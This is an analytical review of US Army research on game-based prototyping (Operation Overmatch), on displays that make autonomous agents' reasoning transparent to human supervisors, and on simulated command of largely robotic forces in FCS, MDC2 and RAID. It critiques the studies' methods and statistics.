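The Army tried the approach on a larger group in December 2014. Vogt, Megiveron and Smith (2015), in a conference paper also called *Early Synthetic Prototyping*, describe four days of testing with 76 soldiers at Fort Bliss, Texas. The soldiers tried four future technologies in the game, including a light combat vehicle that could raise or lower its suspension. They liked raising it to see over obstacles, but some kept rolling the vehicle over at speed. The researchers thought this was probably caused by the game's physics and the difficulty of judging speed on a screen. Players also wanted more armour, even though it might make the vehicle slower and more likely to roll. Three quarters of the soldiers felt that results from the game would correlate with the real world, but nobody had checked the game against a real vehicle.

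The online version became *Operation Overmatch*. *Gamers shape future force* (Robinson, August 2017) reported that the Army was looking for players. Teams of eight used crewed vehicles, robotic vehicles and drones to fight each other in cities. Once Army engineers had judged a change to a vehicle's engine plausible, developers could make it with a few keystrokes. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Vogt, who oversaw the project, told Defense One that the engineers had rejected a gun he wanted to put on an unmanned vehicle because firing it would have flipped the vehicle over (*The Video Game That Could Shape the Future of War*).

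About 500 soldiers began the first beta test, a trial by users outside the development team, in October 2017, and the Army planned to add 500 more (Vergun, 2017, *Soldiers begin battlefield testing using computer gaming*). Others had already tried earlier versions. Army Times reported that the project leaders asked players how they used each piece of equipment, how many vehicles a platoon should have and what they would change about a machine. Players could answer on a discussion board, and the game recorded what they did.

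Two companies had contracts to analyse the recordings. SoarTech looked for the features of a player's surroundings that prompted particular actions and drew them as networks. Decisive Analytics grouped data on place and time into types of behaviour, which it could use to predict what a player would do next. Defense One reported that both companies developed their methods on commercial games such as Dota 2 because *Overmatch* had so far produced little data. The companies would still have had to show that these methods worked for soldiers doing military tasks.

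The project leaders also wanted to rank equipment by results. In the U.S. Army's *Game. Mission set. Overmatch*, written in 2018, they describe giving players a virtual budget so that they would not simply pick the most advanced equipment. They propose a measure of usefulness:

tactical utility = probability of mission success / total burden.

They do not define burden. If it means cost in the game's currency, a vehicle that succeeds in 60% of missions at a cost of 3 scores 0.20, and one that succeeds in 50% at a cost of 2 scores 0.25. But a vehicle that succeeds in only 10% of missions at a cost of 0.3 beats both, with a score of 0.33. Designers would therefore have to set a minimum success rate before using the ratio, or it might favor a cheap vehicle that hardly ever works.

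### What a crowd adds and who joins it

A large group is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea. Suppose one soldier in 200 would think of a particular tactic. A random group of 24 has about an 11% chance of including such a soldier, while a group of 500 has about a 92% chance. Players also compete, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in the enemy's equipment that its designers missed. When a good tactic appears, hundreds of other players can try to defeat it.

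Adding players does not correct an error that they all share. If the game does not simulate mud, ten thousand soldiers playing it will not discover that the vehicle sinks in mud. They may instead discover weaknesses in the game. One of Murray's players worked out that the defenders in the attack mission could win by killing the prisoners, although the rules forbade killing them. Players may also copy each other. *Early synthetic prototyping* (2016), a later thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, found that when players made videos of their games, the videos affected how people played. If everybody watches the same winning video, a thousand runs may contain far fewer than a thousand independent ideas.

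A less obvious problem is that letting players choose their equipment can bias the results. If two robotic vehicles are equally good, strong players might win 70% of their matches with either one, and weak players 40%. If there are as many strong players as weak ones, but 80% of the strong players choose vehicle A and 80% of the weak ones choose vehicle B, vehicle A will win 64% of its matches and vehicle B only 46%. Assigning vehicles at random would remove this bias, but players would lose the freedom to build their own, which was part of the game's attraction.

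The players were also self-selected. Anyone with a military email address could sign up, but recruitment relied on word of mouth and the developers' outreach, so the game probably attracted soldiers who already liked computer games. At Fort Bliss, where unit leaders had picked the participants, only 42% said they used a desktop or laptop computer for games, and most used consoles. Some saw little use in the game and much preferred live training. They would be unlikely to download *Overmatch* in their spare time, yet many of them would have to operate the finished robot. An interface that satisfied experienced players could still be too hard for the eight officers in Murray's study who never played.

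Self-selection affects comments as well. Only 17% of the Fort Bliss soldiers took part in gaming blogs or forums, and some found the idea of talking to Army scientists intimidating. Most comments on a discussion board would probably come from a confident minority. Recordings include everyone who plays, but they don't show why players act as they do. When Vogt and colleagues showed replays from Fort Bliss to managers and vehicle designers, the viewers immediately asked why the players were doing things, where they were looking and what they were saying. The researchers could not tell them. Better recording can capture a player's speed or line of sight, but researchers still have to ask players for their reasons, as Murray's interviewers did.

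The game also drew far fewer players than the project leaders had hoped. From the Fort Bliss survey, they estimated that soldiers might provide a million hours of play a month. The game had about 1,000 players in 2017, who would have produced only about 730,000 hours a month even if they had played day and night. Even with 50,000 players, each would have had to play 20 hours a month to reach a million. The survey was a weak basis for the estimate because soldiers had reported how much they played games of their own choosing, and they had not yet shown that they would keep returning to an unfinished Army game.

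### What reached the designers

The best-documented results of *Overmatch* are early players' requests for waypoints to control drones and for a warning when an enemy was jamming them. Major General Robert Dyess, who then led the Army Capabilities Integration Center, said this feedback would go to the people who write requirements and buy equipment, Vergun reported. Murray's officers had also wanted waypoints, for a ground vehicle, three years earlier. Since different people made the request in a different game, it was probably more than a reaction to one awkward keyboard layout.

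Vogt said soldiers had also given valuable feedback on how crewed and unmanned vehicles work together, and had found bugs in the game. But the Army still had to learn how to put this feedback into a form engineers could use, according to a report carried by Army Times in late 2017. Dyess said in the same report that he was not sure the project would work. The U.S. Army's *Operation Overmatch* (2017) also gives the analysis a modest official aim, which is to tell developers what capabilities have the most potential for further study.

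In mid-2018 the game was still in beta testing, with its first full release due in 2019. It had no soldiers on foot, so it could not yet address the problem that had troubled Murray's players most, which was how to lead a robot while also moving and fighting. The project leaders wrote that many of their research questions had no funding. Their account and the press reports describe player feedback and plans to use it, but they do not identify any specification or purchase that changed, or any design that was cancelled, as a result. Waypoints and jamming warnings may have influenced later work without anyone recording where the ideas came from. To show such an influence, the Army would have needed to log each request and the resulting decision, including requests that engineers turned down.

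## What a display should say about an autonomous machine's reasons

Murray's officers steered their robotic vehicle themselves, so they never asked why it had turned. When an autonomous vehicle turns on its own, its leader may see only an icon moving the wrong way across a map. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tried to work out what else the display should show, then tested their ideas on people supervising simulated machines.

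Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information an interface could give about an agent into three levels. An agent here is a robot or software that chooses actions or recommends them to a person. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goal and plan. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints behind the plan. Level 3 adds the expected outcome, the chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are. They call how well an interface lets a person understand all this its transparency. They drew on Endsley's account of situation awareness to define the levels.

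### One message from a robot that changes its route

Suppose a robot carrying supplies for an infantry squad leaves the path along a stream and starts up a hill. Its message to the squad leader could contain any of these lines.

| Level | Line in the message | What the leader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State and plan | Leaving the stream path. Going to the rally point over the hill. | Tell the squad where to expect the robot |
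| 2. Reasons | Radio jamming reported along the stream. | Check the reason against what the squad knows |
| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Arrival at 14:20, ten minutes late. Slope not surveyed, so it could be 14:40. | Decide whether the delay is acceptable |

The reason matters because the leader may have newer information than the robot. If another squad destroyed the jammer an hour ago, the leader can send the robot back to the stream. Without the reason, the detour looks odd, and the leader has to guess whether to interfere. The predicted arrival time also helps, because a leader who needs the ammunition by 14:15 can reject a detour that would make the robot late, whatever caused it.

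Each step builds on the one before in Endsley's account, but Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three levels. They suggest that a leader in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They expect extra information to add to the leader's workload and warn that people misread probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Designers should therefore consider showing ranges or graphics, and should train people to read them.

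Chen and colleagues also do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If the extra information shows that a robot often misjudges slopes, its leader should trust it less.

### Three displays for a squad robot

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the three levels on 45 college students in groups of fifteen. The students watched an icon move along a fixed path through six scenarios. The icon represented a small robot accompanying a squad. The students answered questions as they watched but could not give the robot orders.

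All the students saw four symbols that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical parts and communications. One group saw only these symbols. A second group also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the robot, such as smooth or difficult ground, clear or jammed radio, and friendly or enemy shelling. The last group saw the zones drawn fainter or stronger to show how certain each one was, along with a second set of symbols that predicted the robot's state at the end of the route.

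The zones give only a limited kind of reason. A student could see that the robot had crossed difficult ground before its mechanical symbol turned yellow, but the robot's path was set in advance, so it had no choice of route for a display to explain.

| Average result | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew why the robot's resources had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
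| Knew the last type of hazard it had crossed | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Score on four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before and after, on a scale from 11 to 77 | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 66 | 78 | 70 |

The first two rows show the largest differences but are the least informative, because the status display did not contain the answers to those questions and the correct response for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left both questions out when they compared all three groups. On the remaining four questions, a combined test found a difference (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any single question after correction for multiple comparisons. The students with projections showed no sign of greater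 awareness than those with reasons alone (p = 0.978).

The trust result is also weaker than it first appears. Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without projections, and the difference in how the groups changed was barely significant (p = 0.045). That group started below the group with projections, and both finished at about 60, so the difference in starting points may explain the result as much as the displays do. A second questionnaire showed no such pattern (p = 0.677). On a third, which students completed only at the end, both fuller displays scored higher than the status display, but the students with the status display had also reported the least trust at the start. Because nobody had to act on the robot's information, the experiment could not establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

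Neither workload nor usability differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.096 for usability). The usability gap between the first two displays was large, at about 0.9 standard deviations, but experiments with groups of fifteen often fail to detect a difference of that size, as the calculations for Patton's experiment showed. Boyce and colleagues describe their work as better suited to a pilot study.

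Their most useful finding for a designer may be which parts of the display students said they had used. Of the fifteen with zones but no predictions, eleven named the zones. Of the fifteen with everything, twelve named the basic status symbols, three named the zones and nobody named the predictions. The fullest display seems to have led students to fall back on its simplest part. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the predictions look less like the current status and giving people more help learning to use them.

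In a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, each participant used every display while also watching a virtual landscape for threats, so the robot no longer had their full attention. This time the display for reasons named the main motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time or resources. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of research on the model, reports that adding projections helped participants understand the robot's reasons and predict its future state. It also raised their trust and did not change their workload. The review reports that these effects were modest, with the display accounting for between 6% and 10% of the variation in scores.

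Predictions improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons, which is a little surprising. A prediction may give a clue to the robot's motive. For example, if the display shows that the robot will arrive late with a full battery, a participant can work out that it is saving power. Showing uncertainty as well brought no benefit.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Besides answering questions about a robot, a leader has to accept or reject the plans an agent recommends. Chen and colleagues classify these decisions with terms from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out faint signals from noise. Accepting good advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting bad advice is a false alarm, and replacing it with something better is a correct rejection. If the leader rejects a bad plan but chooses another bad one, Chen and colleagues count that separately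 as an error.

The theory also has a measure of sensitivity, which separates better judgement from mere willingness to agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here *H* is the share of good advice people accept, *F* is the share of bad advice they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If people accept good and bad advice equally often, d′ is zero. The table compares three made-up displays for an agent whose advice is right in five missions out of eight.

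| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 65% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 76% | 0.58 | 65% |
| Informative | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 79% |

With the persuasive display, users accept more bad plans along with the good ones, so their decisions are no better than with the plain display. A smooth explanation could easily have this effect. A designer who counted only the good advice accepted would rate the persuasive and informative displays equally.

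### Recommending plans for several vehicles

The laboratory's researchers counted how often people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice in a harder job than following one robot. IMPACT, short for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, was a US Department of Defense project in which one person defends a coastal base with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. (UxV means any unmanned vehicle.) The operator works with "plays", templates for common tasks such as scouting a route. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes how the planning software then picks the vehicles and plans their routes. The operator can adjust the plan or choose another.

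Mercado and colleagues built a simplified version for *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). In each of 24 missions, a simulated agent offered its preferred plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions with only state and plan shown, eight with reasons added, and eight with projections and uncertainty added as well. They also received alerts, which supported the preferred plan in 63% of the missions and the backup in the rest, so a participant who always took the preferred plan would have been right 63% of the time.

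The alerts put participants in the position of the squad leader who knows that the jammer is gone. If the display shows that the agent chose a fast boat because speed mattered most, and an alert makes stealth more important, the participant can see what is wrong with the plan. If the display shows less, the participant has to work out how the alert affects each option.

Barnes and colleagues found that participants made better decisions as the display gave them more information, and the best decisions with all three levels. With the two fuller displays, participants accepted less bad advice and also rejected less good advice, so the displays did not simply make them more likely to accept advice. Ratings of trust and usability also rose, but response time and workload did not. However, each participant saw only about three bad recommendations per display, so catching one more would raise that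 person's rejection rate for bad advice by 33 percentage points. The group averages are steadier, but such an experiment is a poor measure of any one operator.

Mercado and colleagues had introduced projections and uncertainty together, so they could not tell which had helped. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added them one at a time. One display gave the plan and reasons, a second added projections, and a third also added uncertainty. Participants again did best with the most information. They improved most clearly at rejecting the agent's first choice when the backup was correct, and their acceptance of good advice followed the same trend.

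This time participants took significantly longer when they had the extra information, although their workload still did not rise. The layout may explain the difference between the two studies. Mercado and colleagues put much of the information on the map, with some text and a pie chart, while Stowers and colleagues moved most of it into a panel of text and sliding bars below. Users may need more time to take in the same facts if they have to look away from the map and read. Comparing both layouts with the same participants would test this explanation.

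Whether the delay matters depends on the job. An operator planning a patrol has time to read, but one with a fast boat approaching the base may not. Designers could show the plan and its projected outcome first and let the operator open the reasons, but none of these experiments tested a display with projections and no reasons, because they always added levels in order. They therefore did not test the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that a hurried leader could do without reasons. A designer could test it by comparing four displays: plan alone, plan with reasons, plan with projections, and plan with both.

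Trust did not keep rising with performance. Users rated the agent's ability to analyse information more highly as the displays showed more, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that trust did not rise further once the displays showed the agent's uncertainty. This is acceptable if the aim is calibrated trust, because people who see where an agent is unsure should reject more of its bad plans but have no reason to think more highly of it overall.

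### When another detail makes decisions worse

Wright and colleagues found a case where adding one detail to an explanation removed its benefit. Their participants guided a convoy of vehicles through a simulated landscape with help from RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third received the recommendation with both the reason and a time, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

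Giving only the reason improved route choices and made participants less likely to accept recommendations without checking them, and it did not increase workload. When the display also gave the time, performance fell to about the level of the group that received no reason. Both of those groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that received only the reason, which made the best decisions, so a designer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have chosen the wrong message.

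The 2018 review argues that the time was ambiguous and that a clearer message might have worked better. This is plausible, since "1 hour" could mean the report is an hour old, the fog is an hour ahead, or the fog will last an hour. But this explanation came after the result. A message reading "fog reported an hour ago, may have cleared" would test it. If people still did worse with the clearer message, the amount of information would be a more likely cause.

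In a second experiment, participants could see information about both the original route and the alternative, and giving reasons had no general benefit. When reasons were given, people who had described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than others, and the reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent participants. A reason probably helps most when it adds information the person can't already see. If the leader's map already shows the fog, a line of text about it gives the leader more to read but no new information.

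Findings on showing uncertainty are mixed too. It helped people choose between plans but did not help people following the squad robot, and the 2018 review suggests that they did not need it for that task. The difference makes sense if uncertainty is useful mainly to someone who has to choose. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still have to find out for which tasks and in which formats uncertainty is worth showing. At other laboratories, Helldin and colleagues found that showing an automated classifier's accuracy and uncertainty improved target identification but slowed users down and raised their workload. In air traffic control, Bass and colleagues found that graphics showing uncertainty about speed and heading were useful, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

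The effect of a confidence rating may also not show up in an average score. When the agent's confidence is low, users may reject more plans, both bad and good. The correct and mistaken rejections can cancel out, leaving the total unchanged even though users relied on the rating every time. To detect this, researchers would need to count hits and correct rejections separately and compare plans with high and low ratings.

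The early evidence also came from a small group of researchers. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, counted five studies that had compared levels of transparency, and Chen co-authored at least three of them, those by Mercado, Selkowitz and Stowers. Researchers in one group tend to share displays, questionnaires and assumptions, so agreement among their studies is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected laboratories would be.

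### Changing the display while the agent stays the same

Early simulation suits questions about displays because the experimenter can keep everything else constant. The simulated robot takes the same path, loses the same battery power and meets the same shelling for every participant, so a difference in their answers must come from the display, from differences between people or from chance. A real robot might slip in mud on one run and not on the next. The experimenter also decides in advance which plans are bad, whereas in the field people may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Testing a new display requires only new graphics and text. The IMPACT researchers used a simulated agent because they could reconfigure it quickly.

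Using a scripted agent also removes some of the hardest problems, because the experimenter writes the agent's reasons. They are short, make sense and match what the agent does. Real planning software may compare thousands of options in a way that no sentence can capture. Barnes and colleagues note that the processing in the full IMPACT system was opaque to its operators, who could instead compare the options on measures such as fuel use and time to target. An experiment may therefore favour a display that engineers cannot fill with accurate reasons from a real system. Its results may also depend on how reliable the experimenter made the agent.

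Displaying a plan's chance of success raises a similar difficulty. In a simulation, the experimenter can ensure that plans rated at 70% succeed about 70% of the time. A built system has to estimate that chance, often in conditions its designers never tested. If plans rated at 70% succeed only half the time, the rating may lead operators to accept plans they would otherwise have questioned.

A fixed agent cannot learn from the person either. In the simplified IMPACT experiments, participants could choose the backup plan but could not tell the agent that speed no longer mattered. The full system let operators revise the constraints and ask for more of the rationale. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extends the model to cover this exchange, in which the person also shares goals, reasons and expectations. The squad robot's later display already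 showed what the robot took the soldiers to be doing, so a soldier could see if it had mistaken a rest for an ambush. The next step would be a control for correcting the mistake.

The need to explain a machine's reasons is more pressing when its control software is learned. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory prototype for supervising satellites that neural networks steer. The operator sees the satellite's state, the action the network proposed, and the action the satellite took after a separate program checked the proposal against safety limits. The operator can tell from a difference between the two actions that a limit came into play, but still does not know why the network chose an action that passed the check. The team drew on research into trust in automation to design the interface,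 but left testing it with operators to future work.

A simulation could test some of this before such software is ready. For example, the experimenter could make a few of the explanations false. The squad robot might report jamming along the stream when it had turned because of a faulty sensor, while the leader's own radio worked normally there. The experimenter could then count how many leaders noticed the conflict, to learn whether the explanation helped them check the robot or merely reassured them. If most accepted the detour, the designer could show the radio signal readings instead of the explanation and rerun the same missions.

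## Commanding a largely robotic force that was never fielded

The displays in the transparency experiments explained one robot or one plan at a time. In the early 2000s, the US Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme was planning units in which a commander with a few assistants would direct many robotic vehicles and sensors. The vehicles would be fast and lightly armoured, and would survive by finding the enemy with drones and ground sensors and destroying it from far away. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes this as trading heavy armour for information. The approach would work only if soldiers could take in the information and act on it in time.

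The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Army tested command of a largely robotic force in simulation. *Human Performance Essential to Battle Command*, by Lickteig, Sanders and colleagues, reports on the four experiments of the Future Combat Systems (FCS) Command and Control programme, which ran from October 2001 to March 2003. Its successor, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control (MDC2), ran from 2004 to 2007. The Pentagon cancelled FCS in 2009, so nobody could repeat the simulated battles with the finished force.

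### Four officers and eight screens

*Measurement Methods for Human Performance in Command and Control Simulation Experiments* (Sanders, 2003) analyses the first three experiments. Four lieutenant colonels served as commander, battlespace manager, information manager and effects manager ("effects" is the Army's word for fire and other ways of attacking a target). They sat in a command vehicle with eight screens and directed robotic ground vehicles and aircraft against a Red force. Each experiment lasted two weeks and included 9 to 11 battles of 60 to 90 minutes. The experimenters made some battles harder by changing the enemy or reducing the automation. They named the hardest level "Too High" because they wanted to find the group's limit.

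Lieutenant colonels usually command battalions, whereas these experiments concerned small units. More junior officers might have coped less well with the same screens.

Researchers transcribed what the officers said and sorted it, along with their actions on screen, into four functions: plan, see, move and strike. An analyst needed about a day to code an hour of talk. Coding the screens took about eight days and recorded more than 1,000 actions. Sanders had such a record for only one battle, the tenth run of Experiment 2. The most detailed figures on how the officers spent their time therefore describe four people in one 90-minute battle.

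Sanders's estimates of talking time in Experiment 1 are nearly a quarter too long. He multiplied each officer's word count by an average time per word of 1.00 second, taken from seven battles, but for the last battle he divided words by seconds instead of seconds by words. The group spoke 6,377 words in 3,420 seconds, which is 0.54 seconds per word, not the 1.86 he used. Correcting this lowers the average to 0.81 seconds. Comparisons between officers in the same battle are unaffected, because every officer's word count is multiplied by the same figure.

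For Experiment 2 he calculated 0.45 seconds per word by dividing the whole length of the battle by the number of words, as if somebody had been speaking at every moment. He remarks that the officers seem to have communicated faster, but this figure can't show that they did.

### The Commander Support Environment

The officers used prototype software called the Commander Support Environment. It showed them the battlefield and let them open data on friendly and enemy vehicles. In the MDC2 prototype, software continuously combined reports from all the sensors into one shared picture, so nobody had to plot each sighting by hand.

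An officer sent a sensor somewhere new by drawing a route for a drone or ground vehicle. Officers could also give robots sets of combat instructions in advance and change them as the battle developed. When a sensor detected an object, an officer opened the sensor's image and decided what the object was, a task the researchers called human target recognition. After an attack, someone opened another image to judge whether the target was out of action, a task known as battle damage assessment.

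*Predicting Rapid Decision-Making Processes Required by the Dismounted Objective Force Warrior* (Littleton and Freeman, 2003) applies a four-stage scheme from automation research to military technology. The scheme helps show which of these decisions software could take over. At the first stage, software collects information, such as the position of an enemy rocket launcher. At the second, it interprets that information, for example by marking the ground the launcher threatens. At the third, it recommends a safe route or a plan of attack, and at the fourth, it issues the order. The Commander Support Environment did much of the collecting and combining of information, but the officers still had to recognise targets.

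That limits what a commander gains from automating later stages. Suppose he sets attack guidance before the battle, meaning rules on which targets to attack first and with what. One rule might assign a missile to every confirmed rocket launcher, but the software can apply it only after somebody has confirmed that the object is a launcher. In the recorded battle, the officers took an average of 17.9 seconds to examine an image for recognition, so 40 detections would take about 12 minutes to examine. An alert for every detection would not shorten the work and might interrupt the person doing it. Designers could restrict alerts to objects that would change the plan, but the software would then need a way to recognise those objects itself.

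### Giving the staff another job

In Experiment 1, a higher headquarters examined the target images. For Experiment 2, the experimenters moved this work to the four officers. In the recorded battle, 68 of the information manager's 400 actions were image analysis, and these took 976 of the estimated 2,986 seconds he spent on all his actions.

Sanders calls this an increase of 17% in tasks and 33% in time, but these percentages are shares of the new totals. Relative to the other work, the images added about 20% more actions and 49% more time, so a designer who counted only clicks would have badly underestimated the burden.

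Even the time is approximate. Sanders assumed five seconds for each short action, although most took less, which understates the share of time spent on images. But the information manager may have left some images open without looking at them, which would overstate it. Nobody logged screen actions in Experiment 1, so these figures can't be compared with those from an earlier battle.

The commander carried out 219 actions in the battle, and he also examined images. In both his quietest and his busiest ten minutes, he spent his time at the screen on target images and sensor data, and did not use the terrain tools or move vehicles himself. This could be sensible if he was checking a target on which the plan depended, but looking at an image may also have drawn him into a job that somebody else should have been doing. To tell which, researchers would have to match each image he opened with his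 next order.

After each battle, the officers rated their workload on the NASA scale. In the two harder kinds of battle in Experiment 2, the commander reported less workload than the other three officers. The group may have protected him from routine work, as a staff should, but a sample of four is too small to tell whether the difference came from his role or from his individual traits.

Across all three experiments, workload rose slightly with the planned difficulty of the battle (a correlation of 0.285, which accounts for about 8% of the variation). The 127 ratings came from only about 30 battles, and Sanders warns that difficulty was probably confounded with the order of the battles. His workload measure also averaged four separate ratings that barely agreed in Experiment 1 (a consistency of 0.06, where 1 is perfect), though their consistency reached 0.86 in Experiment 2.

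### Seeing the enemy and understanding the picture

In MDC2, a Blue force of US Army soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought a Red force played by military professionals. The simulation recorded every Red soldier's actual position and what Blue's sensors had detected. Researchers inferred from the Blue soldiers' words and actions what they understood. The researchers could then distinguish a failure to detect the enemy from a failure to understand what the sensors had found.

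As a made-up example, suppose 12 enemy vehicles are hiding in a forest. The sensors detect 9, and the commander correctly accounts for 6 of them. Perfect sensors would detect all 12, but if he still understood only two thirds of what they found, he would account for 8. A display that let him understand everything the existing sensors detect would raise the number to 9.

The second kind of failure was common. Kott and colleagues report that the commander assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. Commanders and staff often dismissed or misread correct information because it conflicted with what they already believed. They also overestimated how complete their knowledge was, perhaps because the sensors and displays gave them a feeling of "I can see it all." Commanders who overestimated the enemy slowed their advance to gather information they did not need, and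 those who underestimated it moved into close contact knowing too little.

Commanders also had trouble keeping track of where their sensors had looked, and when. An empty patch on the map could mean that a drone had searched it a minute ago and found nothing, or that nobody had searched it. Commanders commonly failed to notice gaps in coverage. Kott and colleagues link these gaps directly to poor awareness of where the enemy was and to a greater risk of ambush, but give no figures for how much awareness fell as coverage fell.

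A display could shade each part of the map according to how long ago a sensor last covered it. To test this, an experimenter could hide an enemy in unsearched ground beside the obvious route, then count how many leaders with and without the shading send a drone ahead. The shading would have to account for what each sensor can detect, because a drone that flew over a wood may have recorded only treetops.

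The difference between the information available to Blue and to Red was a key predictor of who did better in battle, and Blue found it critical to limit what Red could see. Red's weaker sensors were useful only at short range, so Blue lost part of its advantage when it closed in. A leader's display should therefore probably estimate what the enemy can see, which one group of Murray's players had wanted to know during the chase.

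Kott and colleagues call the evidence that awareness improves results "unequivocal". The direction of causation is less certain, because the winning side destroys the other's sensors and keeps more of its own. An experimenter could settle this by giving randomly chosen teams better information before the battle begins.

Talking to colleagues did not reliably help. Of seven episodes of collaboration that researchers examined in one MDC2 experiment, three improved the decision-maker's awareness, two distracted from something more important, and two strengthened a wrong interpretation. Seven episodes are too few to give a rate, but they show that agreement within a team is a poor test of whether the team is right.

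Because everybody had the same picture on the screen, commanders also assumed that their subordinates understood their intentions. The subordinates could see where the commander had sent a vehicle, but not what he wanted it to achieve. An interface for a robotic force may therefore have to show the reasons for human orders as well as the reasons for the machines' actions.

### Software in place of a staff

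If people misread good information, software might help them interpret it. DARPA tested this idea in another programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), which ran from 2004 to 2008. RAID was a decision tool for a commander fighting irregular infantry in a city. It estimated where hidden enemies were and predicted what they would do next.

*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes wargames run in pairs. The same commander fought one game with four human experts, two in operations and two in intelligence, and the other with the RAID software in their place. A commander at this level would not normally have such a staff during a battle, so this was a harder test for RAID than a comparison with normal staffing would have been. Because each commander played both games, one could affect the other, and the researchers discarded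 a few pairs for contamination.

In the first phase, the experimenters paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions. A real enemy would not wait, so these games could not test whether the commander would have time to read the predictions during a battle. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes experiments in which the commander called up RAID's estimates with one click, typically every 5 to 15 minutes. He gave orders almost continuously, though lulls of two to five minutes were common. The games usually took place in a comfortable conference room, and nobody tried to reproduce the stress of combat.

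The researchers measured the typical distance between an enemy's true position and its estimated position. RAID's errors were smaller on average than the human staff's, and commanders with more accurate estimates scored better in the wargames. RAID had no military experience to draw on, so the information it needed must have been in the data the staff also had. Kott and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the staff fixating on a familiar enemy pattern and discounting evidence that Red had changed its tactics.

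Their awareness was also worse in games where they collaborated more. Kott and colleagues suggest that discussion used up attention. But a confusing battle might equally cause both more discussion and more mistakes, so this correlation is a weak reason to limit discussion among the staff.

RAID could be accurate on average and still make a few large errors, so its average accuracy isn't enough to determine how far a commander should rely on it. One confident mistake about an ambush could do more harm than many slightly better position estimates would do good. Before fielding such a tool, researchers would need to let Red learn how it works and try to fool it, then see whether commanders noticed when it went wrong.

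### Predicting decisions that nobody has had to make

Hendrix and Crabb note that senior Army leaders suggested FCS might demand different thinking than the existing force did. Designers and trainers needed to know which decisions would change. Littleton and Freeman worked on this problem for the Objective Force Warrior, a set of planned technologies for soldiers on foot.

Littleton and Freeman interviewed six experts, four of whom had trained soldiers in urban combat. They first asked about things that new equipment would not change, such as what usually goes wrong in a city and what inexperienced leaders fail to notice. The experts ranked ten challenges and put the need for a simple, flexible plan first. Littleton and Freeman then paired each challenge with each of the four stages of automation, which made a grid of 40 cells, and asked the experts to predict the benefits and pitfalls in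 each cell. These questions are easier to answer than a question about what a future leader will need, because the expert has to think about only one known problem and one kind of help at a time.

The experts identified almost two dozen trade-offs. For example, a map of enemy positions would let a platoon leader plan a route instead of improvising one from incomplete radio reports. But he would have to filter more information, imagine a flat map in three dimensions, and reconcile it with what a squad leader could see from the street. A designer could test this by giving the two leaders different views and checking whether they agree on which window a shot came from.

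Littleton and Freeman built a simple two-player game to test such predictions. A platoon leader and a squad leader cleared buildings with simulated heat sensors that showed people behind walls, while enemies fired from windows or came out of the sewers. The sensors made planning simpler and helped the players concentrate on the enemy, but they may also have given them false confidence in what the technology could detect.

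This was a single exercise with two players. Both were analysts at the company that built the game and were apparently among the six experts interviewed, so they may have played in ways that fitted their own predictions. Still, false confidence also appeared among the soldiers in MDC2, who used different software for a different kind of battle, so it is worth testing for in any new sensor display.

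When Littleton and Freeman searched Army documents and articles for technologies to put in the grid, most of the concepts they found would collect or analyse information. So few would choose or carry out an action that the company had to invent more examples. Planners had apparently given more thought to supplying leaders with information than to relieving them of decisions. In MDC2, more than half of all decisions were about acquiring information, and some commanders concentrated on managing sensors and delegated their other tasks.

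### What remained after the cancellation

Some of the real network reached the field before the programme ended. Defense One's *Army puts FCS network through paces in demo* (2008) describes the first large-scale test to link every level from satellites to vehicles and soldiers' equipment. A consultant to the Army said that the network had performed well despite glitches. But MDC2's commanders already had the information that a working network delivers, and they had difficulty understanding it.

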